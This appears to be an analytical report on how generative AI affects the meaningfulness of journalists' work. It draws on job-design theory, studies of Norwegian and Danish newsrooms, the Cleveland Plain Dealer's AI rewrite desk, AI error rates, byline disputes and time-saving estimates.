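| Characteristic | What it measures | Editing articles | Checking drafts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skill variety | How many different skills the job needs | 5 | 3 |
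| Task identity | Whether she completes a whole piece of work | 4 | 3 |
| Task significance | How much the work affects other people | 6 | 6 |
| Autonomy | How freely she decides how to do it | 5 | 3 |
| Feedback | How clearly the work shows her whether she is doing it well | 4 | 4 |

Significance stays at 6 because a false accusation in a draft would do as much harm as one in a reporter's article, and she may be the only person who reads the draft before publication.

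Hackman and Oldham combined the ratings into a motivating potential score:

Score = (variety + identity + significance) / 3 × autonomy × feedback

Scores can range from 1 to 343. The sub-editor's job scores 15/3 × 5 × 4 = 100 when she edits and 12/3 × 3 × 4 = 48 when she checks drafts. The score falls by more than half, although no single rating falls by more than two points.

The score measures how motivating a job is, which differs slightly from how meaningful it is. In the original model, only variety, identity and significance make work feel meaningful. Autonomy makes people feel responsible for the results, and they learn the results from feedback. Under that model, the part of the sub-editor's score that concerns meaning has fallen only from 5 to 4. Later researchers often count autonomy as a source of meaning too, which seems right for journalists, who tend to care a lot about who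 decides what goes into a story.

If the publisher were willing to undo part of the change, it could let the sub-editor decide how to handle each draft. This would return autonomy to 5 and raise the score from 48 to 80. Or it could give her back some of the writing and let her follow articles through from the start, which would restore variety and identity but not autonomy, and raise the score only to 60. Under this formula, then, giving her more control raises the score more than giving her back tasks.

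This advice depends entirely on multiplying ratings. If the five ratings are added instead, the job's score falls from 24 to 19. Restoring autonomy alone raises it to 21, while restoring variety and identity alone raises it to 22, so the tasks matter more than autonomy.

Hackman and Oldham multiplied the characteristics because they thought that a job with almost no autonomy or feedback could not motivate anyone, however varied it was, and multiplication gives such a job a very low score. The main criticism is that the evidence doesn't support this extra complication. Yitzhak Fried and Gerald Ferris reviewed the research in 1987 and found that adding up the characteristics predicted workers' reactions at least as well as multiplying them. Multiplying also makes the result depend on an arbitrary choice of scale. If the sub-editor gave the same answers on a scale from 0 to 6, her score would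 fall by 62.5% instead of 52%, while the simple total would fall by five points on either scale.

The five characteristics make a useful checklist of what a new tool might change, but nobody should take the 48 very seriously. The checklist also leaves out dealings with other people, and Anwar notes that Oldham and Hackman recognised in 2010 that these matter too. When AI writes the draft, the sub-editor can no longer argue with a reporter about the opening paragraph, and she may miss those arguments more than the editing.

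### Automated news in Norway

Gunhild Ring Olsen used some of these characteristics to study automated journalism, in which software turns data such as football results into short news texts with little or no human involvement. Olsen's 2023 study, which Anwar summarises, covered two Norwegian news organisations that already published such texts. Olsen divided meaningfulness into an inward and an outward side. The inward side is realising one's own potential, which Olsen linked to variety, identity, significance and autonomy. The outward side is whether the work serves the wider good and whether the worker's values match the employer's aims and culture.

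Reporters found their work less meaningful, partly because they felt automation had left them with less variety, less autonomy and less room to develop. They also thought their employers were putting technology first, which conflicted with the reporters' own principles and made them feel unappreciated, frustrated and not good enough.

Editors and developers benefited from automation, which made their own work more varied, and they regarded it as a long-term investment essential to the organisation's goals.

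The simplest explanation for the split is that editors chose the software and developers built it, while reporters had to work with it. A developer who writes a program to report football matches has a new and interesting task that they can see through from start to finish. If this is the reason, involving reporters in the design might help them too, though a newsroom needs only a few people to design a tool that everyone will use. Editors and developers may also have spoken well of the project because they were responsible for it.

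Olsen describes such software in more detail in an earlier article in Journalistica's *Journalistik på kanten* (2021). In 2019 Olsen spent four days at the regional newspaper *Adresseavisen* and seven at the news agency NTB, and interviewed 23 people: eight reporters, eight editors, five developers and two project managers. NTB's most advanced program wrote football reports of about 150 words. *Adresseavisen* had a "real estate robot" that wrote about 50 words on each house sale, giving the address, the price and the names of the buyer and seller.

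All three groups accepted these robot-written texts as journalism but thought they were poor, with no creativity or critical sense. One reporter at *Adresseavisen* found it "absolutely crazy" that the texts had sold subscriptions. That is uncomfortable for anyone who judges the worth of their work by what it does for readers, because some readers were evidently willing to pay for the robot's work.

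The programs took over very little of reporters' work. When Olsen asked at NTB whether reporters' tasks had changed during the years of automation, he was told they had not, and one editor said that from day to day the automated stories "do not mean much". Few reporters would miss writing 50 words about a house sale. If software this limited can make reporters find their work less meaningful, the tasks it takes over cannot be the whole reason. Reporters may mind more what the investment suggests about their employer's opinion of them. One of the German local journalists interviewed by Cifliku and Heuer had a similar complaint: "I want to see more respect for our work."

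Staff cuts are another possible cause. Both newsrooms had shrunk considerably over the previous decade, and an NTB reporter called the pace of work "absolutely insane". Reporters under that pressure have less variety and freedom whether or not software writes the football reports, and could easily blame automation. Interviews at two organisations cannot separate the effects of staff cuts from those of automation.

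Generative AI could do more damage on the inward side than the Norwegian robots did, because it can draft the articles reporters are proud of as well as the ones they find dull. It could also relieve them of far more drudgery. Research on other workplaces doesn't settle which effect is larger. The Economist's *Machines might not take your job. But they could make it worse* describes a study by Milena Nikolova, Femke Cnossen and Boris Nikolaev, who found that industrial robots made jobs feel less meaningful regardless of workers' age, gender, skills or type of work. This is bleaker than Olsen's result because no group gained. But factory robots are very different from drafting tools, and García-Ruiz and Rocchi (2025), in *Can Work Be Meaningful Under Algorithmic Management?*, cite research according to which the effects of robots and AI on meaningful work are still uncertain.

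### What Danish journalists worried about first

Olsen's reporters described a change that had already happened, while *A Little of that Human Touch* (Møller, van Dalen and Skovsgaard, 2025) studied what ordinary Danish journalists expected from AI. The journalists largely agreed that it could streamline news production. They worried about job losses and public trust in journalism, but mainly as problems for the profession as a whole. Their more immediate worry was that AI would make their own jobs less meaningful and undermine their identity as journalists.

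The study was qualitative, so it is better evidence of what kinds of worry journalists had than of how many had each. "More immediate" is the researchers' interpretation of what journalists told them, not a comparison of scores. The study was also done earlier than its publication date suggests. Møller and colleagues used it to write the questions for their survey, which began in March 2024, so the journalists were reacting to the chatbots of 2023 or very early 2024.

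Which worry comes first may depend on how secure journalists feel in their jobs. A journalist who expects to be employed next year has room to think about whether the work will still be interesting. After McClatchy's September layoffs, those who kept their jobs at the *Idaho Statesman* may well have worried about their salaries first. Still, the Danish finding shows that a promise of no layoffs would not have addressed many journalists' most pressing worry.

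The Danish journalists responded by redefining their strengths as judgement, empathy and creativity, which they considered beyond AI. Møller and colleagues conclude that AI is prompting journalists to put the "human touch" at the centre of their expertise.

The qualities journalists say make their work meaningful may not be a lasting guide to which tasks a newsroom should leave to people, because journalists have changed what they emphasise before. According to Olsen's article in Journalistica, when Arjen van Dalen examined reactions to automated news in 2012, journalists emphasised creativity, analytical skill, personality and the ability to write complex sentences. They gave less weight to speed, factuality and objectivity, which software could also offer. Software can now write complex sentences too.

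*Reinforce, readjust, reclaim* describes how publicity material spread through American newspapers in the 1920s. Journalists distinguished themselves from press agents by stressing objectivity, balance and news analysis, which the agents seemed unable to provide.

This is a sensible way to defend an occupation's status, but it makes the list a less reliable guide to what makes the work meaningful. A journalist may praise empathy because it is the best part of the job, because software can't do it, or both. Journalists who value empathy most should be content to spend more time interviewing and less time writing, while those who praise it mainly because writing no longer sets them apart may badly miss writing. Asking them what AI cannot do will not reveal their reason, so it would be better to ask which tasks they would keep even if software did them perfectly.

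### Fixed and flexible meaning

Some journalists might be unable to answer that question, because they do not think of the job as a set of separate tasks. This was Jiang and Wrzesniewski's main finding when they studied how people cope when an occupation they love is collapsing. They interviewed 72 unemployed or former American newspaper journalists in two rounds over five months, and 22 other people. They argue that losing a job in a shrinking occupation is harder than an ordinary job loss, because the same kind of job may not exist anywhere else.

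The journalists fell into two groups. Some saw the writing, the relationships and the public service as inseparable, and thought none of them would be meaningful in another occupation. Jiang and Wrzesniewski call this seeing the meaning of work as fixed. These journalists generally tried to stay in journalism and hoped it would recover. Others saw the meaning as flexible. They also mourned the decline of newspapers, but thought they could do a part they liked, such as writing, elsewhere. They generally began building new careers.

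In Knowledge at Wharton's *Are Careers in Journalism Over?*, Wrzesniewski says the people with a fixed view often took work that paid "pennies on the dollar" compared with their earlier pay. Those with a flexible view found ways to keep going, but never considered the new work nearly as meaningful as journalism.

The study was about leaving journalism, but Wrzesniewski thinks the distinction also applies to journalists who stay and whose jobs change because their newsroom hands tasks to software. She says even a promotion can be hard on someone with a fixed view if it changes the mix of tasks and relationships that made the job feel whole.

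Jiang and Wrzesniewski cite research by Nishani Bourmault and Michel Anteby on the Paris metro, where drivers and station agents became managers when trains on some lines became automatic. None of them had lost a job, and all had formally been promoted, but the former drivers took the change far worse than the former station agents did. The drivers had found meaning in direct, personal contact with passengers, which they no longer had as managers.

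Two reporters with identical working weeks could react in opposite ways if their newspaper decided that software would write their articles from their notes. The first became a reporter because she likes getting people to talk, so she loses a task she could do without and gains time for one she loves. The second values an interview because she will turn it into an article in her own words and under her own name. More hours of interviewing don't make up for this loss, and may make it worse, since each interview now ends with her handing over her notes. The job characteristics model would probably still give both reporters the same ratings for skill variety and task identity. A newsroom in Cleveland whose reporters no longer write presumably employs both kinds of reporter.

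Someone with a fixed view of the job may still accept some changes. Hardly anyone thinks transcription is part of being a journalist, so the second reporter might give it up as gladly as the first. Her reaction to losing a task depends on whether she considers it part of being a journalist, which her editor can't learn from a timesheet. Letting people adjust their own tasks, which researchers call job crafting, would avoid this problem as long as the publisher didn't insist on automating the tasks they wanted to keep.

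Some reporters who now feel that journalism without writing is not journalism may also change their minds after a few years. Jiang and Wrzesniewski describe research by Sally Maitlis on musicians and dancers whose injuries ended their careers. Their profession had been central to who they were, yet they eventually built new working lives that they valued. Reporters who did the same would be adapting to a loss, though, so a publisher could not fairly claim to have preserved the meaning of their work.

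The reporters with the most to lose may also be the least likely to resign. People with a fixed view tended to stay in journalism despite terrible pay and even worse prospects. So if few reporters leave after a publisher automates writing, that is poor evidence that they still find the job worth doing.

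## Task recalibration: the argument, and a newsroom that took writing away from reporters

Task recalibration means changing which tasks journalists keep, hand to software or take on, so that they stay in control of the work. The German local journalists Cifliku and Heuer interviewed wanted software to do their desk chores and leave them the interviews and investigations.

### Crafting, redesign and retraining

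Recalibration overlaps with job crafting, a term Amy Wrzesniewski and Jane Dutton introduced in 2001 for changes workers make to their own jobs. Some of the hospital cleaners they studied had taken on small tasks nobody asked for, such as talking to patients, and saw themselves as helping people get well. When a manager makes the changes, it is called job redesign.

A sub-editor is crafting her job if, on her own initiative, she starts using a chatbot for search wording and spends the time she saves ringing reporters about gaps in their stories. If her editor orders the same swap, that is redesign, and she may enjoy it less even though the tasks are identical. Retraining changes her skills, but a course in data analysis won't change her working week until somebody gives her data to analyse.

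Recalibration can come about through crafting or redesign, but it requires that tasks move between people and software and that journalists keep control. The second condition makes the claim that recalibration keeps work meaningful hard to disprove, because a newsroom that hands tasks to software and leaves its reporters with less control doesn't count as having recalibrated. A fairer test is whether work stays meaningful when tasks are reassigned to software, whoever makes that decision and however much control journalists keep.

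### An old promise

Long before ChatGPT, researchers were promising that software would free journalists from simple, repetitive tasks. In *Without journalists, there is no journalism*, a review of 223 texts on automation and AI in the media, Peña-Fernández, Meso-Ayerdi and colleagues (2023) trace this idea back to Arjen van Dalen's 2012 article and through a string of later ones. Some writers added that journalists would produce more complex articles or do more investigation, and one said they could return to the essence of their profession. Peña-Fernández and colleagues attribute these hopes mainly to theoretical work. The journalists in the studies they reviewed tended to see automation as a danger to the profession's integrity.

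Most of the software in that literature resembled the Norwegian football and house-sale programs. Few reporters wanted to write such texts, so it was easy to believe they would lose nothing by giving them up. With generative AI, the promise extends to ordinary news articles. In *The AI turn in journalism*, Dodds, Zamith and Lewis (2025) think it plausible that AI could take over journalism's "grunt" work and let journalists go back to in-depth investigations and on-the-ground reporting. They add that this would require breaking from the business logic that has pushed newsrooms to publish more and more with less.

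### The argument in four premises

Written out, the argument is:

1. Software does the handed-over tasks well enough.
2. This saves time, even after people have checked the output.
3. The time goes to reporting, and not to job cuts or more output.
4. The tasks that remain are the ones that make the work meaningful.

Therefore, reassigning tasks preserves meaningful work.

Premises 2 and 3 are about hours, so testing them means comparing time use across many newsrooms. Premises 1 and 4 are about particular tasks, so a close look at one newsroom can reveal a lot about them.

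Even if all four premises are true, the conclusion does not quite follow. It would follow only if premise 4 meant that the remaining tasks would still be meaningful without the others. People with what Jiang and Wrzesniewski call a fixed view of their work would deny that those tasks would be.

A defender could also use a weaker premise than premise 4. A reporter who likes writing might still be better off giving it up for an extra day of interviews, which she likes more. But she would be exchanging one meaningful task for another, and an editor who proposes this should not call writing drudgery.

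### How the Cleveland rewrite desk works

Chris Quinn edits *The Plain Dealer*, Ohio's largest newspaper, and its website, Cleveland.com. In February 2023 Quinn wrote that AI might free reporters for deeper work but was not ready, according to Cleveland Scene, a local weekly. In October 2025 Quinn advertised for someone to run an AI rewrite desk. The advert, MLive Media Group's *AI Rewrite Specialist*, offered $67,500 a year and included the phrase "reimagining the legendary newsroom rewrite desk for a new era".

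Joshua Newman, who had covered the University of Texas for another website, got the job in January 2026. Oremus and Nover describe the routine in their *Washington Post* report, *A newspaper has a new star writer. It isn't human*. A reporter types up notes and quotations and sends them to the desk. The rewrite editor prompts an AI tool to turn them into a full draft, reviews the result and sends it back to the reporter, who checks it again before publication. The tool is an in-house version of ChatGPT from the paper's owner, Advance Local. Sometimes the reporter has gathered nothing and the desk just rewrites a press release.

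The desk mostly handles short, straightforward stories from three suburban counties, Lorain, Lake and Geauga, where the paper closed most of its offices more than a decade ago. Staff still write most of the longer pieces themselves. So Quinn's phrase "removing writing from reporters' workloads" applies only to some reporters and stories, though one reporting fellowship apparently involved no writing at all, only filing notes to the AI tool. A recent graduate withdrew an application for the fellowship after learning this. Quinn complained about the withdrawal in a column on 14 February 2026, which set off weeks of criticism from other journalists.

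The paper needed the desk partly because of its earlier AI tools. Columbia Journalism Review's *In This Cleveland Newsroom, AI Is Writing (But Not Reporting) the News* (2026) explains that the newsroom had already adopted software that searched websites for story leads, gave feedback on editing and helped with first drafts. The software turned up more stories than expected, and reporters typed more than ever.

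### An extra day, or four stories a day

Quinn wrote that the change had "effectively freed up an extra workday" each week for every reporter. Leila Atassi, the editor who oversees the desk, told Columbia Journalism Review that reporters had produced the same number of stories per week as before and spent the saved time reporting in the field. But Oremus and Nover reported that Quinn said the reporters covering the three counties are now expected to file four stories a day.

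Both statements could be true. Four stories a day is 20 in a five-day week, or 16 if the reporter spends one day in the field and files nothing. An eight-hour day allows two hours per story, which leaves little time to get to know a police chief. But if two of the four are press releases that take half an hour each, seven hours remain for the other two. The important missing number is how many stories these reporters filed before. If it was ten a week, their output has roughly doubled. Since Quinn presents the desk as a way of restoring suburban coverage that the paper had lost, the total number of stories from those counties has probably risen. Four stories a day is still far fewer than at Quartz, a business news site where one reporter who appears to rely heavily on AI produces more than 50 a day, according to *Quartz website mainly produced by one AI-assisted reporter* (Waugh, 2026).

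### What the reporters say

Hannah Drown covers Lorain County, where she grew up. As an example of the extra reporting time, Atassi cites Drown's work on a proposed land deal there, for which Drown "sat at kitchen tables" with farming families. Her notes to the desk on the possible repossession of 41 sheriff's cruisers became a 600-word article. Drown calls using the desk "tagging in my teammate", and says she still outlines the story and decides what the news is and what tone to take. An AI tool that scans transcripts of school board meetings alerted her to an overcrowded high school. She wrote that story herself, and it led to a longer feature on the growth of a small farming community.

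Other staff were much less happy. Four current and former journalists told Oremus and Nover, on condition of anonymity, that the growing reliance on AI had harmed quality and morale. One staff member called the push to adopt AI "existential" and said, "You see your own mortality in this." Another had tried to use the tools and was surprised to be told in an annual performance review that they used AI too little.

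It is hard to know which account is more typical. Drown spoke under her own name about a project her editors had promoted, and one of them had held her up as its success, so it would have taken courage to tell a reporter that she hated it. The four anonymous journalists could speak more freely, but some had already left, and people with a grievance are more likely to talk to the *Washington Post*. Even if all four still worked in the newsroom, they would be under 6% of its 71 employees. An anonymous survey of everyone who files to the desk would be more useful than either account.

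If managers mark reporters down for using AI too little, then reporters are not choosing which tasks to hand over to it, and that makes Cleveland a case of job redesign. Drown seems to have kept control of her stories, while the colleague with the bad performance review had less control over how to work.

### Does the software do the job well enough?

Whether a draft is good enough depends on what people asked the software for and what they do with the draft before publication. Some of the worst embarrassments happened when people let software supply the facts. In May 2025 the *Chicago Sun-Times* and the *Philadelphia Inquirer* ran a syndicated summer reading list recommending books that do not exist. In Cleveland, the software writes from facts the reporter supplies. "We don't trust the AI for any original stuff," Quinn told Oremus and Nover.

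Atassi acknowledges that the rewriting tool makes things up, and says it makes the most mistakes with quotations. This is a serious weakness, because a slightly smoother version of what a sheriff said looks just like a real quotation. Newman can compare the draft with the notes, but only the reporter knows if the notes were incomplete, so the second check, by the reporter, is necessary.

Atassi said in February, about six weeks after the desk started, that no such errors had reached publication. This covers only the errors somebody noticed. If three reporters, one for each county, had each filed four stories every working day, they would have filed about 360 by then. Finding no errors in 360 stories is compatible, at the usual 95% level of confidence, with a true error rate of up to 0.8%, or about one story in 120. At that rate the desk would publish about 25 faulty stories a year. Many human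 reporters do worse, so this would be a decent record, but six weeks without a known error is not enough to show that the desk's true error rate is even lower.

Evidence from other newspapers is less encouraging. *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2026) found that AI-generated articles were 8.2 times more likely than human-written news to contain made-up claims. These were published articles, so the claims got past whatever checks the newspapers had. How serious this is depends on how often human-written articles contain such claims. If one in 200 does, then so does about one AI-generated article in 24, which no editor should accept. If the human figure is one in 2,000, the AI figure is about one in 240. The newspapers that publish the most AI text may also have the fewest editors, in which case weak editing would explain some of the difference. The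 tools have also probably improved since those articles were published.

Careful newsrooms also make mistakes with AI. Arana (2026) reports in *The Daily Beast's AI Could Crack Jokes. It Couldn't Check Facts* that *The Daily Beast*, an American news site, tried using AI with safeguards to write 150-word summaries of news stories, and an error still got through. Tobitt (2026), in *AI in journalism*, keeps a running list of AI mistakes that includes the *New York Times*. The list shows that mistakes happen at good newspapers, but not how often, because nobody tracks the AI-assisted articles that were fine.

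Gina Chua, who runs a journalism centre at the City University of New York, thinks AI can plausibly write simple stories that convey the information, though they will not win prizes. This seems right, and premise 1 is probably true for the suburban briefs as long as both checks happen.

In September 2026, Cleveland.com put government reporter Kaitlin Durbin's byline on an Express Desk article that she apparently hadn't reviewed. The article, about a county law director stepping down, ran while she was on her honeymoon. *Journalist Accuses Ohio's Main Newspaper* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) quotes Durbin's statement that she "did not write or review a word of it". The site removed her name and said it had added a reporter's byline in error. *The Cleveland Plain Dealer’s AI department co-opted a staffer’s byline* (Dynamics of Writing, 2026) quotes Quinn calling it "a simple mistake, the result of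 a miscommunication between a couple of editors".

Quinn may well be right, and nobody has said the article was inaccurate. But the reporter whose name was on it could not have checked it, and nothing in the process stopped publication. This can hardly happen when reporters write their own articles, because there is no article until they write it. Dynamics of Writing, a blog for journalism teachers, argues that people who oversee automated work tend to pay less attention to detail. If so, the checks that make premise 1 plausible will weaken as the drafts improve and editors get used to finding nothing wrong.

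### Are the remaining tasks the meaningful ones?

Quinn argued to Oremus and Nover that AI should do whatever parts of the job it can and people should do the rest. This rule sorts tasks by whether software can do them. Premise 4 is about whether people value them. The two can come apart, as in these examples for a reporter who likes to write:

| | She finds it dull | She values it |
|---|---|---|
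| Software can do it | Typing out an interview | Writing the article |
| Software cannot do it | Waiting outside a closed meeting | Talking to a farmer at the kitchen table |

Quinn's rule frees the reporter from typing and lets her keep the interviews at the kitchen table, as promised. But it also takes away the writing and still leaves her waiting outside the meeting. The rule and the premise led to nearly the same result when AI could do little more than transcribe. Now they lead to different results, and not only in Cleveland. Some of the Danish journalists whom Holsbo and colleagues surveyed in late 2024 were already losing tasks they enjoyed.

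A task that one person finds a chore can also be someone else's whole job. A *Plain Dealer* staff member objected when Quinn spoke of handing over transcribing, proofreading and copy-editing, because "that 'busy work' used to be someone else's job". So Premise 4 is an argument about reporters, and a publisher can't use it to reassure the whole newsroom.

### Typing, thinking and authorship

People who defend the Cleveland desk tend to describe writing as output. Quinn hoped reporters would spend less time typing up information, and Atassi speaks of reporters "chained to production". If writing were only output, nobody would lose much by giving it up. Critics such as Philip Lewis, an editor at HuffPost, think writing is so central to the job that an editor who wants to remove it "should just resign".

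Writing a news story means deciding what the story is, putting the facts in order, noticing what is missing, and choosing the words. A reporter writing the article about the sheriff's cruisers might realise, while writing a sentence about how much the county owes, that she doesn't know whether the figure includes interest, and ring the county back. Software given the same notes can produce a smooth sentence that avoids the issue, and a reporter who reads it may not notice that anything is missing.

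Drown partly answers this. She decides what the news is and outlines the story before she sends it, so much of the thinking happens before any drafting. She says the system works as long as "I give the notes and the correct and proper information that I need to". A reporter who knows that someone else will write from her notes may take better ones, and may find the gap about interest while outlining. This is likely to work for a 300-word brief, where gaps are easier to spot, but less likely to work for an investigation, where reporters often don't know what they think until they have a draft. Nick Diakopoulos, who studies AI in journalism at Northwestern University, said that today's tools struggle to judge how credible a source is or to decide a story's main point. He worries that readers will learn what happened in their community without learning why it matters.

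A newsroom could test this easily. If writing exposes gaps in the reporting, reporters who write their own briefs should ring sources back after starting a draft more often than reporters who send notes to the desk. If both groups ring back equally often, the argument that writing is a way of thinking would be much weaker, at least for short news.

A reporter can do all the thinking for a story and still mind that the words are not hers. Drown said of one desk story that "obviously it's not going to look exactly like I would have written it", and did not seem troubled, but others would be. When Durbin found her name on the article about the law director, she asked whether Cleveland.com thought "they just own my name now". In October 2026 unionised journalists at two other Ohio papers, the *Akron Beacon Journal* and the *Record-Courier*, withheld their bylines over an AI tool from their employer,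 USA Today Co., according to The NewsGuild's *Journalists in Ohio withhold bylines over journalistic integrity concerns* (2026). GBH (2025) reported that the company, then called Gannett, had been using a tool named Espresso in the Boston area since at least March 2025 to draft articles from community announcements. At least one reporter's byline appeared on several of the tool's articles.

In Cleveland, a story that the tool drafts from a reporter's notes carries only the reporter's byline, according to Columbia Journalism Review. The reporter shares the byline with "Advance Local Express Desk" only after doing minimal work, such as forwarding a press release. Quinn compared the tool to Microsoft Excel, which newspapers never disclosed using. The comparison works for facts, because readers who trust Drown's reporting can trust it in either form, but it doesn't work for authorship. Readers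 assume that the person named at the top of an article chose the words, whereas nobody reads a spreadsheet's arithmetic as the reporter's own voice. Many newspapers don't correct that assumption. *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* checked 100 articles it had flagged as AI-written and found that five disclosed the use of AI.

### The old rewrite desks

The best defence of the Cleveland arrangement is historical. Big-city newspapers had rewrite desks for much of the twentieth century, and some of the reporters who phoned in their notes hardly ever wrote a story. Everyone still considered them journalists, and many presumably loved the work. So writing cannot be essential to a reporter's job, and someone who says it is may just be describing the job as it has been in recent decades.

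The usual reply is that a human colleague did the writing on a rewrite desk, which matters in two ways. First, the rewrite staff had the pleasure of writing that the reporters gave up, so the newsroom as a whole didn't lose it. In Cleveland a tool does most of the writing, and the one person on the desk prompts it and checks the result. Second, the rewrite staff and the reporters thought through stories together, because the rewrite staff asked questions. Someone who had to describe a robbery would ask the reporter over the phone which way the man ran and whether the shop was open, and the reporter would go and find out.

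The Cleveland tool could easily restore the questions by reading a reporter's notes and, before drafting anything, listing what a reader would want to know that the notes do not answer. Reporters might find this list more useful than the draft. But the old arrangement also gave two people jobs they could each be proud of, and the list would not restore that.

We also learn little from the history about people who became reporters to write. The graduate who withdrew is one of them. One applicant is very weak evidence about journalists in general, but such choices may add up. If people who want to write avoid newsrooms like this one, and those who only want to report seek them out, the staff will be content with the system after some years. A survey at that point would seem to show that the change had kept the work meaningful, even though the staff were content because people who wanted to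 write had stayed away.

### Where the line moves

Quinn has not proposed to hand over everything. He told Oremus and Nover that part of the experiment is to find the point at which stories become so complex that "using the rewrite specialist is not efficient". That is a reasonable way to run a small newsroom, but it means the boundary depends on what the tools can do. As the tools improve, it will become efficient to hand over longer and more complex stories, including the features that Drown still writes. Premise 4 could therefore be true of the suburban briefs in 2026 and false of the same reporter's job two years later, even if nobody decided to make the work less meaningful.

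Cleveland.com extended its use of AI from text to video in April 2026. Some of the AI-generated videos feature a talking cartoon skyscraper, and in another, animated versions of Quinn and the content director, Laura Johnston, discuss marriage age laws. Alex Mahadevan of Poynter described one video of each kind and reported that neither had an AI disclosure. During the basketball playoffs, the site posted a video of Ethan Sands, who hosts its Cleveland Cavaliers podcast, that also turned out to be AI-generated, according to the sports media site Awful Announcing.

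"We're using AI because we don't have resources to do it any other way," Quinn said of the videos. If that is right, they took no task away from anyone, since no one would have made them otherwise. The Sands video is a harder case because the software imitated a part of the job that a podcast host surely likes, talking about basketball to an audience. Sands still hosts the podcast, so he has lost little so far, but the video shows that the newsroom does not reserve enjoyable tasks for people on principle.

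### How newcomers would learn

Even reporters who are glad to give up short articles usually learned their trade by writing them. A trainee who writes 300 words on a council vote has to find out who voted which way, spell the names correctly and decide what goes first. Then an editor moves the fourth paragraph to the top and explains why. After a few hundred of these, the trainee can write something harder. One *Plain Dealer* staff member told Oremus and Nover that AI tools deprive younger journalists of this on-the-job training. This objection is separate from the complaint that handing over writing makes a job less enjoyable, because a newsroom could lose its way of training reporters even if its experienced reporters lose nothing by giving up short articles.

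In response, Quinn suggested to Columbia Journalism Review that reporters straight out of college could work on the rewrite desk and learn there what makes a good story. The idea has some merit, because a trainee reporter sees only her own stories, whereas a graduate on the desk sees notes from several colleagues every day. She learns which facts a good reporter brings back and how they fit into a finished article. She would also have to reject bad drafts and say why, which is closer to editing than most people get in their first job.

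But the newspaper also relies on the desk to catch the software's mistakes. Spotting a distorted quotation or a misleading first paragraph takes judgement that new graduates have not yet had a chance to develop, and it is harder when the prose is fluent. The advertised salary is above the American median for journalists, which suggests that the paper wanted somebody experienced. Staffing the desk with beginners would therefore improve training but weaken one of the two checks that premise 1 depends on. It would also train very few people, unless the desk grew well beyond its single specialist.

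A newspaper could instead have trainees write the simple stories themselves for a year or so before using the desk. This would take some time, though not much if the stories are as quick to write as people say. The bigger obstacle is that the newspaper would pay for the training and another employer might benefit when the trainee left, so each publisher has some reason to leave the training to others.

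Beginners have little power to object. In The Objective's *It's healthy for student journalists to raise concerns about AI* (2026), an early-career journalist writes that most of the reporting jobs they come across call for knowledge of AI tools, and that some have titles such as "AI-assisted reporter". The writer wonders whether it will soon be necessary to choose between getting a job and criticising generative AI. If many beginners feel this way, editors will hear few complaints from the people whose training is at stake, and may not find out what those trainees failed to learn until they need one of them to run the desk.

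## Whether AI saves time, and whether reporting gets it

The editor who oversees Cleveland's rewrite desk told Columbia Journalism Review that reporters had gained an extra day a week in the field, which is 20% of a five-day week. In a large Danish survey from late 2024, people who used chatbots at work reported saving 2.8% of their hours, or a little over an hour in a 40-hour week. An extra day a week could change what a reporter's job consists of, but the Danish saving would leave time for one long interview.

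The argument for recalibration depends on software saving time even after people have checked its output, and on that time going to reporting.

### Estimates of the time saved

Humlum and Vestergaard (2025), in *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, took the Danish figure from the survey they used in their payroll study. Reported savings ranged from 0.6% of hours for teachers whose schools did not encourage chatbots to 6.8% for marketing staff whose employers did. Journalists also write a lot, but they can be sued for a mistake about a named person, so they probably save less than marketing staff after accounting for the time spent checking the text. The average is low partly because the typical user used a chatbot only every third or fourth day. On the days people used one, they saved about 25 minutes.

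OpenAI's own survey of 9,000 workers at 100 companies found a much higher saving of 40 to 60 minutes a day, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Finds AI Saves Workers Nearly an Hour a Day on Average* (2025). OpenAI has an interest in a high figure because it sells the software, but its survey was also published a year after the Danish one, when the tools were better. Both surveys rely on workers' own estimates, and hardly anyone times the same job with and without a chatbot.

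Microsoft measured the time instead, in an experiment with over 6,000 office workers. *Early Impacts of M365 Copilot* (2025) reports that people who used Copilot, the company's AI assistant, spent half an hour less each week reading email and finished documents 12% faster. Half an hour is 1.25% of a 40-hour week. The 12% is harder to convert into working hours, because a document can sit untouched for days before someone finishes it. *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* (2025), which also studied access to Copilot, found no change in the number of documents people completed as main editor.

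Published timings from newsrooms are scarce, and most come from publishers. A Reuters spokesperson told Digiday's *From fringe to frontline* that its journalists had transcribed almost 7,000 minutes in a month with an AI tool, saving "dozens of hours". If 1,000 journalists shared a saving of 100 hours equally, each would gain six minutes a month, but a few people with long interviews to type up probably gained most of the time saved.

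These figures mostly describe software that did one step at a time. RuntimeWire's agents can now draft an article in almost no time, but checking still takes a while. Suppose a reporter needs two hours to write an article, or 45 minutes to check one that AI has written. A tool that takes 15 minutes to produce the draft saves her an hour. An instant tool saves an hour and a quarter, which is the most that faster drafting can save. To save more, she would need drafts that require less checking, or she would have to check them less.

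### Checking AI's work in the Norwegian election

*The GenAI Catch-22* shows what checking involved at Norway's four largest online news organisations: the broadcasters NRK and TV2, and the tabloids *VG* and *Dagbladet*. It draws on 13 interviews held between January and November 2025, two with each of four managers responsible for AI and one with each of five journalists. One of the two researchers was a journalist on leave from NRK, which helped with access but may have affected what people told her.

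In January, three of the managers expected to offer chatbots that would answer voters' questions, and the two broadcasters hoped to use AI to check politicians' claims during live debates. They dropped these plans before the election on 8 September. The chatbots were not accurate enough, and test users showed little interest in them. The fact-checking software could not pick out the three claims worth checking from the 300 or so in a debate.

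AI was used instead in the party selection quizzes, which ask voters about political issues and show which parties agree with them most. People completed NRK's quiz 2.9 million times in an election with 3.2 million votes, so a mistake about a party's position could mislead many voters.

| Newsroom | What AI did for the quiz | How people checked it | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| NRK | Translated staff's own text, searched party programmes | The quiz maker corrected it himself | He stopped using the tool |
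| TV2 | Searched party programmes, wrote summaries for rewording | The quiz maker queried answers that looked wrong, and colleagues gave feedback | Four or five errors slipped through |
| *Dagbladet* | Suggested missing topics, summarised programmes, placed parties on a scale | The journalist compared two AI systems and checked facts where they differed | He felt it saved time |
| *VG* | Suggested questions, simplified the language for young people | House rules required a person's approval | At least one AI question ran without rewording |

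TV2 gave the job to a student intern because its experienced political journalists had other work. She would have preferred to do it by hand but didn't have time. She asked follow-up questions when an answer looked wrong, but not consistently when it looked right. Checking this way misses plausible errors, and more errors seem plausible to someone who doesn't know the subject. One AI-written question used the phrase "working capital", which opponents of Norway's wealth tax use to make their case. She removed it only because an economics journalist noticed it.

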